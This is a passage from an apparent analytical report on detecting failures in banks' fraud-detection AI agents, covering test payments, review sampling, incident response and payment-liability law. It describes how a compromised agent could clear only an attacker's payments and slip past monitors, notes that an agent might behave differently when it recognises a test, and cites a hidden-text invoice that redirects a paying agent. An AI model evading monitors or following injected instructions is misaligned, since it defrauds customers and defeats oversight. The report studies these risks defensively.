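Alarms of this kind cannot detect a change that affects only outcomes. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Solozobov, an independent researcher, demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans by monitoring a credit model's inputs, scores and confidence. The monitors responded when he altered the borrowers' data but registered exactly zero change when he changed only which borrowers defaulted, because none of them used the outcomes. Similarly, if criminals start making payments that look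 like honest ones, the agent's scores and refusals can stay normal while losses rise.

A second fraud-detection agent can reveal some of what these counts miss. According to Solozobov, the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models in shadow mode, where they score live payments but don't decide whether the payments go through. A bank could run a second agent this way and investigate when it disagrees with the first unusually often. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both agents make.

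### Test payments

A seeded test payment is a harmless record made to look fraudulent. If a working agent has a 90% chance of flagging each test, independently of the others, it would clear all ten in a set of ten about once in ten billion sets (0.1¹⁰).

If the firm sends a test every ten minutes and raises an alarm after five misses in a row, it will find a complete failure in under an hour. About 17 frauds worth €7,000 will have gone through by then. With a sound agent, this rule would give a false alarm about once every two years. Raising the alarm after three misses would be 20 minutes faster but would give a false alarm about once a week.

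These odds depend on the tests differing from one another. Srivastava and Paul's detector flagged 90% of overspending but only 3% of overcharging, so ten tests that all imitated overcharging would usually get past it even when it was working normally. The firm needs to test several types of fraud and record how often the agent normally flags each one.

An agent that clears only an attacker's payments will still flag ordinary test payments. The firm would catch it only if a test payment happened to include whatever triggers the false clearance, such as a particular account number.

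Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, warn in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that an agent might also recognise a test and behave differently. They recommend realistic tests that the system has not seen before. They also compare ways of timing checks. If six monitors each check once an hour, all at the same moment, an attacker has an hour between checks. Spacing the checks evenly cuts the gap to ten minutes, but an attacker can learn the timetable. Adding a random offset to each check makes the timing unpredictable and keeps every gap to 20 minutes or less.

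The tests must not move money. The release check can keep a list of the tests that neither agent can read, and block each one after the fraud-detection agent has given its verdict. The firm also has to keep the test records out of its training data. It can test the release check too, by sending it an order that has no clearance.

### Reviewing a random sample

Reviewing 0.1% of cleared payments means about 1,000 reviews a day, or 83 hours of work at five minutes each. Suppose the reviewers recognise 80% of the fraud they see. While the detector is sound, they find

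50 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.04 frauds a day,

or about one every 25 days. If the detector clears everything, they find 0.4 a day, or one every 2.5 days.

An attacker who adds 20 frauds a day barely changes this. The reviewers would find a fraud every 18 days instead of every 25, and would take 62 days on average to find one of the attacker's. They find one in every 1,250 frauds that get through, so the average loss before the first find is €500,000, whether the thefts take two days or two months.

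Finding one fraud also proves little, because a working detector lets some through too. If the firm raised an alarm whenever reviewers found two or more frauds in a week, the alarm would go off in 77% of weeks if the detector had failed completely, in 6% if it let through the attacker's 20 extra frauds, and in 3% if it was working properly.

The reviewers' mistakes could easily exceed these numbers. If they wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments, they would raise ten false alarms a day. The firm should therefore count a fraud only after the customer has confirmed it. On most days the sample will contain no fraud, so the share of fraud the detector caught will be zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that standard software may display this as 0% or 100%, which looks like a sudden change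 in performance. They recommend showing no value.

#### Choosing which payments to review

The firm can find the fraud sooner with the same 1,000 reviews by choosing payments in proportion to their value. If the average cleared payment is €100, a €400 payment would have four times the average chance of review. Reviewers would find one of the attacker's frauds every 16 days instead of every 62, and the average loss before the first find would fall from €500,000 to €125,000. Making smaller payments would not help the attacker, because every stolen euro carries the same chance of review.

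Sampling by value backfires if the missed frauds are smaller than the average payment. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated random audits of automatically approved transactions in public datasets. His results imply that the average missed fraud was 3.2 times the size of the average approved payment in European card data and 1.2 times in online payment data, but only 0.04 times in Bitcoin data. Sampling by value would therefore have found more than three times as many missed frauds as random sampling in the card data, but only about 4% as many in the Bitcoin data. It could also backfire for European bank transfers, because the average fraudulent transfer is less than half the size of the average transfer. A bank can avoid the problem by sampling large business payments separately.

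Reviewing riskier payments can help even more. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the firm's daily payments go to new payees, including 40 of the 50 missed frauds. If all 1,000 reviews went to this group, reviewers would find 1.6 frauds a day. An attacker who sent 20 more frauds a day to new payees would raise that to 2.4, an increase the firm could probably distinguish from chance in two or three weeks. Some reviews should still be drawn at random from all payments, because an attacker who learned the rule would use familiar payees.

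#### How much review is enough?

Deng proposes a rule for deciding when a bank may let a model approve payments without a person. The bank takes the highest fraud rate plausible given its audits, then adds an allowance for how much the rate could have risen since the audited payments were made. If the total exceeds the bank's limit, people must review those payments.

In one of his examples, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. The highest plausible rate was 1.906%, which was below the 2% limit, so the model could approve the payments. But the audited payments were 15 days old on average. If the bank had allowed for the rate rising by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the same evidence would not have been enough for the model to approve them.

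Audits also take up analyst time that automation was supposed to free. In Deng's online payments, auditing 10% of transactions left people reviewing 23% of all payments. Auditing only 5% raised the total to 27%, because the bank had too little evidence to automate as much, and auditing 30% raised it to 38%. These audit rates are far above 0.1%, but the number of audits matters more than the percentage, and the example firm handles many more payments. By Deng's formula, the firm would need about 7,500 audits that find no errors to be 95% confident that its detector had not failed completely, which would take about a week at 1,000 a day.

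Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's fraud rate unless the bank assumes something about how fast the rate can change. Assuming gradual change may be reasonable when criminals adapt slowly, but it gives no protection against someone who took control of the agent this morning.

### Waiting for fraud reports

Customers eventually report much of the fraud that every other check misses, including fraud that an agent has cleared for a single attacker. According to Solozobov, it takes 30 to 180 days to learn whether a fraud decision was correct.

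A complete failure would show sooner than that, because some victims notice at once. The firm normally receives about 50 fraud reports a day, mostly about older payments. If 5% of victims report within a day, a complete failure would add about 22 reports on the first day, roughly three times the usual chance variation. The attacker's 20 extra frauds would add only one. If the other victims of the attack took about a month to report, the firm would probably notice the increase after five weeks, with about €300,000 gone, which is still sooner than a random sample of 0.1% would reveal it.

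Grouping fraud reports by receiving account can expose an attacker sooner than counting the day's reports. Reports from two victims who have never dealt with each other but paid the same new account are much stronger evidence than two more reports in a daily total.

Reports of fraud can rise even when the detector is not getting worse. If criminals doubled their attempts from 500 to 1,000 a day, a detector that still caught 90% would let through 100 frauds instead of 50. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking the share of fraud caught and the share of honest payments approved, neither of which changes merely because fraud becomes more common. To calculate them, the firm must also find out which of the payments it stopped were fraudulent, and it cannot learn this from customers' reports because a stopped payment has no victim.

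Until a payment's outcome is known, some methods use the model's own estimate instead. For example, a payment that the model rates as 3% likely to be fraudulent counts as 0.03 of a fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) objects that such estimates become unreliable when monitoring is most needed. An attacker who compromises the agent may also control the estimates. The same paper describes an earlier method, developed on Mastercard data, that tracks a card-fraud detector's decline only month by month.

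| Method | Time to notice a complete failure | Time to notice 20 extra frauds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals | Minutes | Never |
| Test payments | Under an hour | Never, unless a test resembles the attacker's payments |
| Random review of 0.1% | 2.5 days to the first find | 62 days to the first of the attacker's frauds |
| The same number of reviews, chosen by value | 15 hours to the first find | 16 days to the first of the attacker's frauds |
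| Fraud reports | One or two days | About five weeks |

### Can monitoring prevent irreversible losses?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot reduce irreversible harm. They distinguish review, which finds harmful actions, from reversal, which undoes them, and prevention, which removes the agent's ability to take them. In their example, an agent has a 0.59% chance of causing an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Such losses make up 59% of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the average loss in that worst 1% is at least $29,700, compared with the institution's limit of $2,500. More review cannot bring this average down to the limit, because they assume that review cannot stop these actions.

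Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that much depends on that assumption. If review can block the action with probability *q*, the minimum loss falls by a fraction *q*. Blocking 80% would reduce it to about $5,900, but the limit would be achievable only if review blocked at least 92%.

They reach a similar conclusion for monitoring over time. Here they assume that the irreversible step takes no time at all, and that monitoring does not affect how often it happens. If such events occur at a rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a period *T* is

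1 − e^(−Λ*T*),

however many monitors the institution has and however quickly they react.

Many payments do not meet these assumptions. Chargebacks can reverse many card payments, and the firm can hold an instant transfer before sending the order to the bank. If the hold lasts longer than the firm needs to detect the fraud and react, monitoring can prevent the loss. Nagaraj and Lee accept this but classify a built-in delay as prevention. Their conclusion then supports giving monitoring time to work.

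The formula also gives the chance of at least one catastrophe from which the system cannot recover. It applies best to a single very large instant transfer, because the first loss may be the only one. But a failing fraud-detection agent usually releases a series of separate payments, and stopping the series is valuable even if the first few are lost. At the example firm, noticing a complete failure within an hour instead of 2.5 days would save more than €490,000.

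#### Agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that adding agents doesn't dilute a risk they all share. In one simulation, they calculate the reserve needed to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. A single agent needs $2,245. A group of 256 independent agents needs only $153 each, because few of them do badly at the same time. If the 256 agents share a model, they need $782 each, because one fault can affect them all. Grouping agents that share a model therefore still reduces the reserve each one needs, but the shared part of the risk remains however large the group becomes.

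If the banks sending and receiving a payment use the same model, both banks' fraud checks could fail at the same time.

Monitors can also share a fault. Nagaraj and Lee's formula for this is effectively the one Kohli used for votes. If the correlation between the monitors' errors is 0.3, even an unlimited number of monitors is equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. If every monitor counts payments but none checks the payee's account number, adding more will not reveal a substituted account.

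Better monitoring may also change what attackers do. In another of their models, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable route and an undetectable one. As the defender spends more on detection, the share of effort on the undetectable route rises from 14% to 99.8%. A bank that relied on refusal counts and test payments would similarly give attackers a reason to get only a few chosen frauds approved. However, the model does not allow the attacker to give up, as a real one might.

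The paper is preliminary, and Nagaraj and Lee chose its numbers to illustrate the arguments instead of estimating them from real systems. It gives good reasons to limit or delay large irrevocable payments, but no estimate of how often a bank's agents will fail.

### Choosing a response

Once the firm suspects a failure, it has to decide what to do with payments still arriving. It can fail open, letting them through without the check, or fail closed, stopping them all. It can also fall back on simple rules, lower its limits, or hold only some irrevocable payments.

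The table compares these for one day of complete failure at the example firm. As before, wrongly stopping a payment costs €5. The other assumptions are invented too:

- Delaying a payment for a few hours costs €1.
- Simple rules catch 60% of fraud and stop 1% of honest payments.
- Lower limits stop half the fraud by value and 1% of honest payments.
- The 20,000 daily payments to new payees are all irrevocable and include 400 of the 500 frauds, and a backup check catches those frauds during the hold.

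| Response | Honest payments affected | Fraud released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | None | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Fail closed | 999,500 stopped | None | €5 million |
| Simple rules | About 10,000 stopped | €80,000 | €130,000 |
| Lower limits | About 10,000 stopped | €100,000 | €150,000 |
| Hold irrevocable payments to new payees | 19,600 delayed | €40,000 | €60,000 |

Failing closed costs 25 times as much as failing open, but only if criminals do not react. If they learned that the check was off and sent 25 times as much fraud, the two would cost the same. Lower limits look mediocre in the table because it assumes no such reaction, and their main benefit is to restrict how much criminals can take if they rush to exploit the failure.

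The size of the payment also matters. If 500 in every million payments are fraudulent, releasing an unchecked irrevocable payment of €10,000 loses €5 on average, which is about what it costs to stop one. Above that amount, stopping the payment is cheaper. The firm should therefore block large irrevocable payments that it can't check, hold smaller ones to new payees, and apply simple rules to the rest.

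Reviewing a day's 20,000 held payments at five minutes each would take analysts about 1,700 hours, so the firm needs a backup detector ready to run.

Solozobov recommends matching the response to the severity of the alarm. The mildest response is more manual review, followed by a stricter policy, a review by the bank's model committee, and a full return to an earlier system. One unexpected fraud in the random sample might justify more manual review. Five missed tests in a row justify an immediate hold. Software can impose it without waiting for a person, which matters at times like the Friday evening when PayPal's filter failed and many banks had nobody watching. If the alarm turned out to be false, an hour's hold on payments to new payees would cost the firm less than €1,000.

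### Isolating the agent and re-examining its clearances

The order of the next steps matters because stolen money moves quickly and repairs can destroy evidence.

1. Make the release check reject all the agent's clearances, including any that it has issued but nobody has used. This works even if an attacker controls the agent or has stolen its key.
2. Switch to the fallback arrangements, and revoke the agent's access to customer data and other systems.
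3. Ask receiving banks to freeze or return suspicious payments that have already gone, starting with large, recent transfers to new payees. This should not wait until the firm knows the cause.
4. Copy the agent's prompt, memory, model version, tool descriptions, messages and logs before anyone restarts or repairs it.
5. Work out when the failure began, using the change log and any clearances that have no matching investigation. A passed test payment shows that the agent had not failed completely at that time, but it could already have been clearing one attacker's payments.
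6. Re-examine everything the agent has cleared since then.
7. Replace the credentials and rebuild the agent from a version that predates the failure.

A different detector needs to re-examine the cleared payments using the original records, because the agent's own reports may be false. After a week of complete failure, the firm would have about seven million cleared payments to re-examine, including 3,500 frauds. It could start with the 140,000 payments to new payees, which would include 2,800 of the frauds. A backup detector that caught 80% of those frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest payments in that group would produce about 3,600 alerts, which would take about 300 hours to review.

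Each confirmed fraud also gives the firm a receiving account to investigate. Looking up all other payments to that account can uncover frauds the backup detector missed, and is probably the best way to find the rest of a selective attacker's thefts. The firm then has to correct its fraud labels before it trains its next model.

The rebuilt agent should start in shadow mode, where its verdicts don't release any payments. The firm can compare those verdicts with the backup detector's, then let the agent clear small card payments, and return irrevocable transfers to it last. Under Deng's rule, human reviewers would keep handling each group of payments until enough recent audits supported automating it again. The firm could shorten the wait by temporarily reviewing 10,000 payments a day. This would provide a week's usual evidence in less than a day but occupy about 120 analysts.

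## Who bears the loss, and what do the rules require?

Suppose a bank's fraud-detection agent wrongly clears a €4,000 transfer to a criminal's account, and nobody can get the money back. Who pays depends mostly on how the criminal obtained the payment, and much less on why the agent cleared it. The law separates unauthorised payments, which the customer did not consent to, from authorised ones, which include those a criminal tricked the customer into making. The table shows who normally bears the loss when the customer is a consumer.

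| What the criminal did | EU now | EU from about late 2028 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took over the account | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank, if the customer reports it promptly |
| Posed as the bank and tricked the customer | Usually the customer | Bank | Sending and receiving banks | Usually the customer |
| Posed as an investment firm and tricked the customer | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | Sending and receiving banks | Usually the customer |
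| Tricked the customer's AI agent | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The late-2028 column describes the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, which was not yet law in early December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. Parliament can still amend or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members. If the EU publishes the regulation between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, about a year later than Ecovis expected.

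### Payments the customer did not authorise

If a criminal logs in to a customer's account and orders a transfer, the customer's bank has to refund it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text that negotiators settled in April, gives the bank until the end of the next business day. A bank with good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence can take up to 15 business days to investigate first.

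The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a stolen card or password and the customer could have noticed the theft. The customer does not have to bear even this amount if the bank's staff, or a company doing outsourced work for the bank, caused the loss. A supplier of fraud-detection agents could well be such a company. If the customer denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove that the customer did authorise it, and a record of successful authentication is not necessarily enough.

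In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss to $50 if the consumer promptly reports a stolen card or code, and allows larger losses if the consumer waits. Businesses have less protection. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a business may bear the loss if its bank followed an agreed security procedure that was commercially reasonable. If a fraud-detection agent was part of that procedure, the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether the bank was reasonable to rely on the agent.

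### Payments the customer was tricked into making

Authentication does little against these scams, so the new EU regulation puts more weight on monitoring payments and sharing information about fraud, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute.

Existing EU law limits refunds to unauthorised payments. The new regulation also entitles consumers to a refund if a criminal deceived them by posing as their bank, for example by copying its website or telephone number. The consumer has to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and the bank can refuse only if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The right does not cover investment scams, romance scams or criminals posing as police officers, according to The Paypers. The negotiators thought that refunding every fraud would cost banks too much and might make customers less careful.

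The UK's reimbursement scheme covers scams that trick customers into making a payment themselves. The sending and receiving banks normally each pay half of the reimbursement, and the maximum was £85,000 per claim when the scheme began. American consumers have no comparable right under federal law.

The EU customer in the investment scam would therefore normally lose the €4,000, but the new regulation makes two exceptions. The payer's bank has to monitor every payment for fraud before carrying it out, and the payee's bank has to do so before making the money available. If the payer's bank cannot show that both banks did this, it must refund the customer. The payer's bank also bears the loss if it had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and did not suspend the payment.

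Who bears the loss can depend on why the payment was falsely cleared. If the fraud-detection agent was offline and the bank let payments through, nobody monitored the transfer and the bank pays. The same probably applies if a thief used the agent's stolen credentials to forge a clearance, since no investigation took place. But if the agent examined the payment and was misled by a hidden instruction, the bank can produce a log of the examination as evidence of monitoring. The customer could answer that an agent under a criminal's influence was not monitoring on the bank's behalf. The regulation does not specify how good the monitoring has to be, so a court may have to decide.

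These exceptions make failing open more expensive. One day of failing open let through €200,000 of fraud at the example firm, and under the new regulation the firm would owe its customers refunds for all of it, including the scams.

### Payments made by the customer's own AI agent

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a very small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the criminal.

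The business has two possible routes to a refund in the UK, and both are doubtful. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance. The bank can argue that the business did so when it gave the agent permission to pay invoices. The business can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not to follow a stranger's instructions. The reimbursement scheme covers businesses this small, but it defines a scam as a criminal manipulating, deceiving or persuading a consumer. RUSI points out that the rules do not specify how this applies when the criminal has manipulated only software.

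The EU's new regulation leaves a similar gap. It treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. That clearly covers an attacker who changes the account number after the agent has placed the order, but it may not cover one who persuades the agent to choose the wrong account. The customer could rely on a passage in the preamble that asks courts to consider the conditions in which the customer consented, since a criminal may have obtained it by manipulation.

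American law may be less favourable to consumers. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access. This does not apply if the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer use it. A bank could try to apply the same rule to an AI agent, although the Act refers to a person.

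How the customer worded the agent's permission could decide such a case. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose recipients. If the permission lists account numbers, a payment to any other account is plainly outside it, and a release check can block the payment before a dispute arises. If the permission only says "pay my invoices", the bank has a better case that the payment was within it, and the release check has no listed account numbers to compare with the payment.

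Banks have their own legal reason to keep the customer's approval as the last step. If a bank leaves out authentication that the new regulation requires, an honest customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment.

### What banks have to check

Of the rules that most directly affect these systems, only the new EU regulation will require a fraud check on every payment. None requires a bank to add a second, independent check of its own.

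| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require a fraud check on each payment? | Does it require an independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payee name check | Applies in the euro area, and elsewhere in the EU by July 2027 | Only of the name and account number | Yes, because the payee's bank supplies the answer |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Awaiting Parliament's vote | Yes, by both banks | Only in that the two banks are separate firms |
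| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | In force | No, only tested systems | No |
| UK reimbursement scheme | In force | No, only a refund afterwards | No |
| US guidance on model risk | Issued in April, not enforceable | No, only a tested model | Independent review of the model, not of payments |
| Nacha fraud-monitoring rules | In force | No, only a process that firms review each year | No |

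Under the Payment Services Regulation, the two banks can use different evidence, so their checks should make different mistakes. The payer's bank can use the customer's normal behaviour, device and payment history, while the payee's bank can use the history of the receiving account. But both can also use information that banks share about suspected fraud, so a false report could mislead both. The regulation's article on monitoring also does not stop the two banks from buying the same fraud-detection agent.

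The agreed text is milder than early summaries of it in two respects. It allows the receiving firm to withhold and return a payment it finds suspicious, whereas the European Parliament announced that the firm would have to freeze the payment. It also does not require the payer's bank to refuse a transfer just because the payee's name and account number differ. The text extends the existing check and warning to all credit transfers, probably from mid-2029, and a mismatch alone does not justify suspending a payment. A bank that fails to carry out the name check properly must refund a payment that goes astray as a result, and can recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank was at fault.

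The regulation also limits how cautious a bank can be. An unusual payment is not by itself a reason to suspect fraud, and a bank that refuses a payment has to give specific reasons, within ten seconds for an instant transfer, unless another law forbids it. However, if a customer raises a spending limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours unless the customer has opted out, which gives someone under pressure from a criminal time to reconsider.

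The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers the reliability and security of financial firms' computer systems. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, using testers who are independent of the system, and consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. A fraud-detection agent that can release payments would probably count as such a system. An annual test might well reveal that several agents share an administrator, but the law does not require the bank to have a second agent check the payments the first one clears.

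**US guidance on model risk.** In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 on how banks should manage their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence criticise a model and get it changed. It also recommends that banks test suppliers' models as well as their own, and consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, since their errors may be correlated.

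This would be useful advice for a bank with two fraud-detection agents, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules. The guidance therefore covers the older scoring model, but not the agent that interprets the score or the release check that enforces the clearance. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI agents.

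Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the US network that carries payroll, bill payments and other bank transfers in batches. Its new fraud-monitoring rules took effect on 20 March 2026 for banks that send payments and for the largest other firms, and in June for everyone else. Receiving banks have a monitoring role for the first time, according to Nacha (2026).

The rules require firms to have processes "reasonably intended" to identify payments that are unauthorised or that someone obtained under false pretences. Firms must review these processes at least once a year. According to the wording reproduced by the payments association PaymentsFirst, they do not have to screen every payment, or screen any payment before processing it. A bank could comply and still discover a wrongly cleared payment only after the money had gone. The rules do not apply to instant payments through FedNow.

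Nacha's rules also let a sending bank consider the other senders' fraud controls when designing its own, according to Venable's *Nacha Risk Management Rules* (2026). This avoids duplicated work, but German banks relied on PayPal's filter in much the same way before it failed.

### Fraud detection under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud (quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*). A bank's fraud-detection agent is therefore usually exempt from the high-risk duties, which include human oversight, record-keeping and protection against attacks such as data poisoning.

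An agent that does more than detect fraud may still fall under the rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the exception for fraud detection does not cover AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance. Such a system stays high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose. A bank that used one agent to judge both payments and loan applications should expect similar questions about the loan work.

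The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties for this group of systems apply from 2 December 2027, and systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

The exception makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair credit decisions. It also means the EU's main law on AI does little about false clearances, and leaves them to payment law and the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

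### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards come closer to describing the problem. In the risk entry that describes false clearances, FINOS attributes such failures to poor isolation between agents, weak authentication of their messages, and databases shared by several agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists insecure communication between agents and cascading failures among the ten main risks for agentic applications. A bank could use either source to find what its agents have in common, but neither specifies how many checks a payment needs.

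The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addresses separation of duties more directly, with a specific control in its catalogue of security controls. The control requires an organisation to identify the duties that different individuals must perform and set their access rights to match. US federal agencies must follow the catalogue, but it is optional for private banks. Because the control refers to individuals, a bank could satisfy it by separating its employees' duties and still let one AI agent both clear and release payments. A bank that adopts the control should apply it to every account that can approve a payment, whether a person or an agent uses it.

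### Is liability a strong enough incentive?

With so little in the rules about independent checks, much depends on whether a bank would pay for one anyway. Adding a second AI check at the example firm, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two checks' errors, would stop about 31 more frauds a day, worth €12,600. Suppose that running it costs €5,000 a day, including the cost of false declines. Customers and banks together gain from it. But the firm gains only if

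*λ* × €12,600 > €5,000,

where *λ* is the share of fraud losses that the firm itself bears. It needs to bear at least 40%.

If scams account for 74% of the losses, as in the European data on transfers, a bank that refunds only the other 26% saves about €3,300 a day, so it would not buy the check. A UK bank that also pays half of the refunds for scams, with victims recovering 88% of their losses, has a *λ* of

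0.26 + 0.74 × 0.88 / 2 ≈ 0.59.

It saves about €7,400 a day and would buy the check. Under the new EU regulation, the check would pay for itself if refunds for bank impersonation covered more than about a fifth of scam losses.

The case that liability is enough is therefore fairly strong in the UK, and for unauthorised payments everywhere. The firm that chooses the fraud-detection agent also refunds the customer, and it knows more about the agent than any regulator does. It also has reason to be careful because customers may leave after a fraud even if they get their money back. The EU's negotiators evidently expect liability to work, because the preamble to the new regulation says that making banks pay for faulty name checks will give them an incentive to run the checks properly.

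Fines can partly make up for a weak incentive. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK £3,779,300 for failing to introduce payee name checks on time, according to RegTech Analyst's *Transaction Monitoring*, and the fines on Metro Bank and Starling were several times larger. For the bank that bears only 26% of losses, the second check costs about €630,000 a year more than it saves. A fine like Bank of Ireland's every seven years or so for going without the check would be enough to change the bank's decision. But regulators fine banks for omitting required checks, and a bank with a single working fraud-detection agent has not omitted any.

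Banks are also likely to spend too little on fraud checks, because customers bear most scam losses under current EU and US rules. Even in the UK, when a sending bank's check prevents a scam refund, half the saving goes to the receiving bank, which did not pay for the check. Under the new EU regulation, online platforms that leave fraudulent content up after someone reports it will sometimes have to compensate banks for refunds. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) stresses that this is conditional and not a general sharing of losses. The technology industry's trade association nevertheless complained that the deal favours "Big Banks and Telcos", Finextra reported. A bank that recovers its refunds from a platform has less to gain from preventing the fraud.

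Banks benefit under the new EU regulation from proving that they monitored a payment, whether or not the monitoring was any good. A complete log from one agent is as good proof as logs from two independent agents. A second agent could even increase the bank's liability. If it flags a payment that the first agent cleared and the bank releases the money anyway, the customer can argue that the bank ignored reasons to suspect fraud. This could happen to a bank that runs a second agent in shadow mode to find out how often the first one is wrong. The bank could avoid the risk by letting the second agent stop payments or, more cheaply, by not running it.
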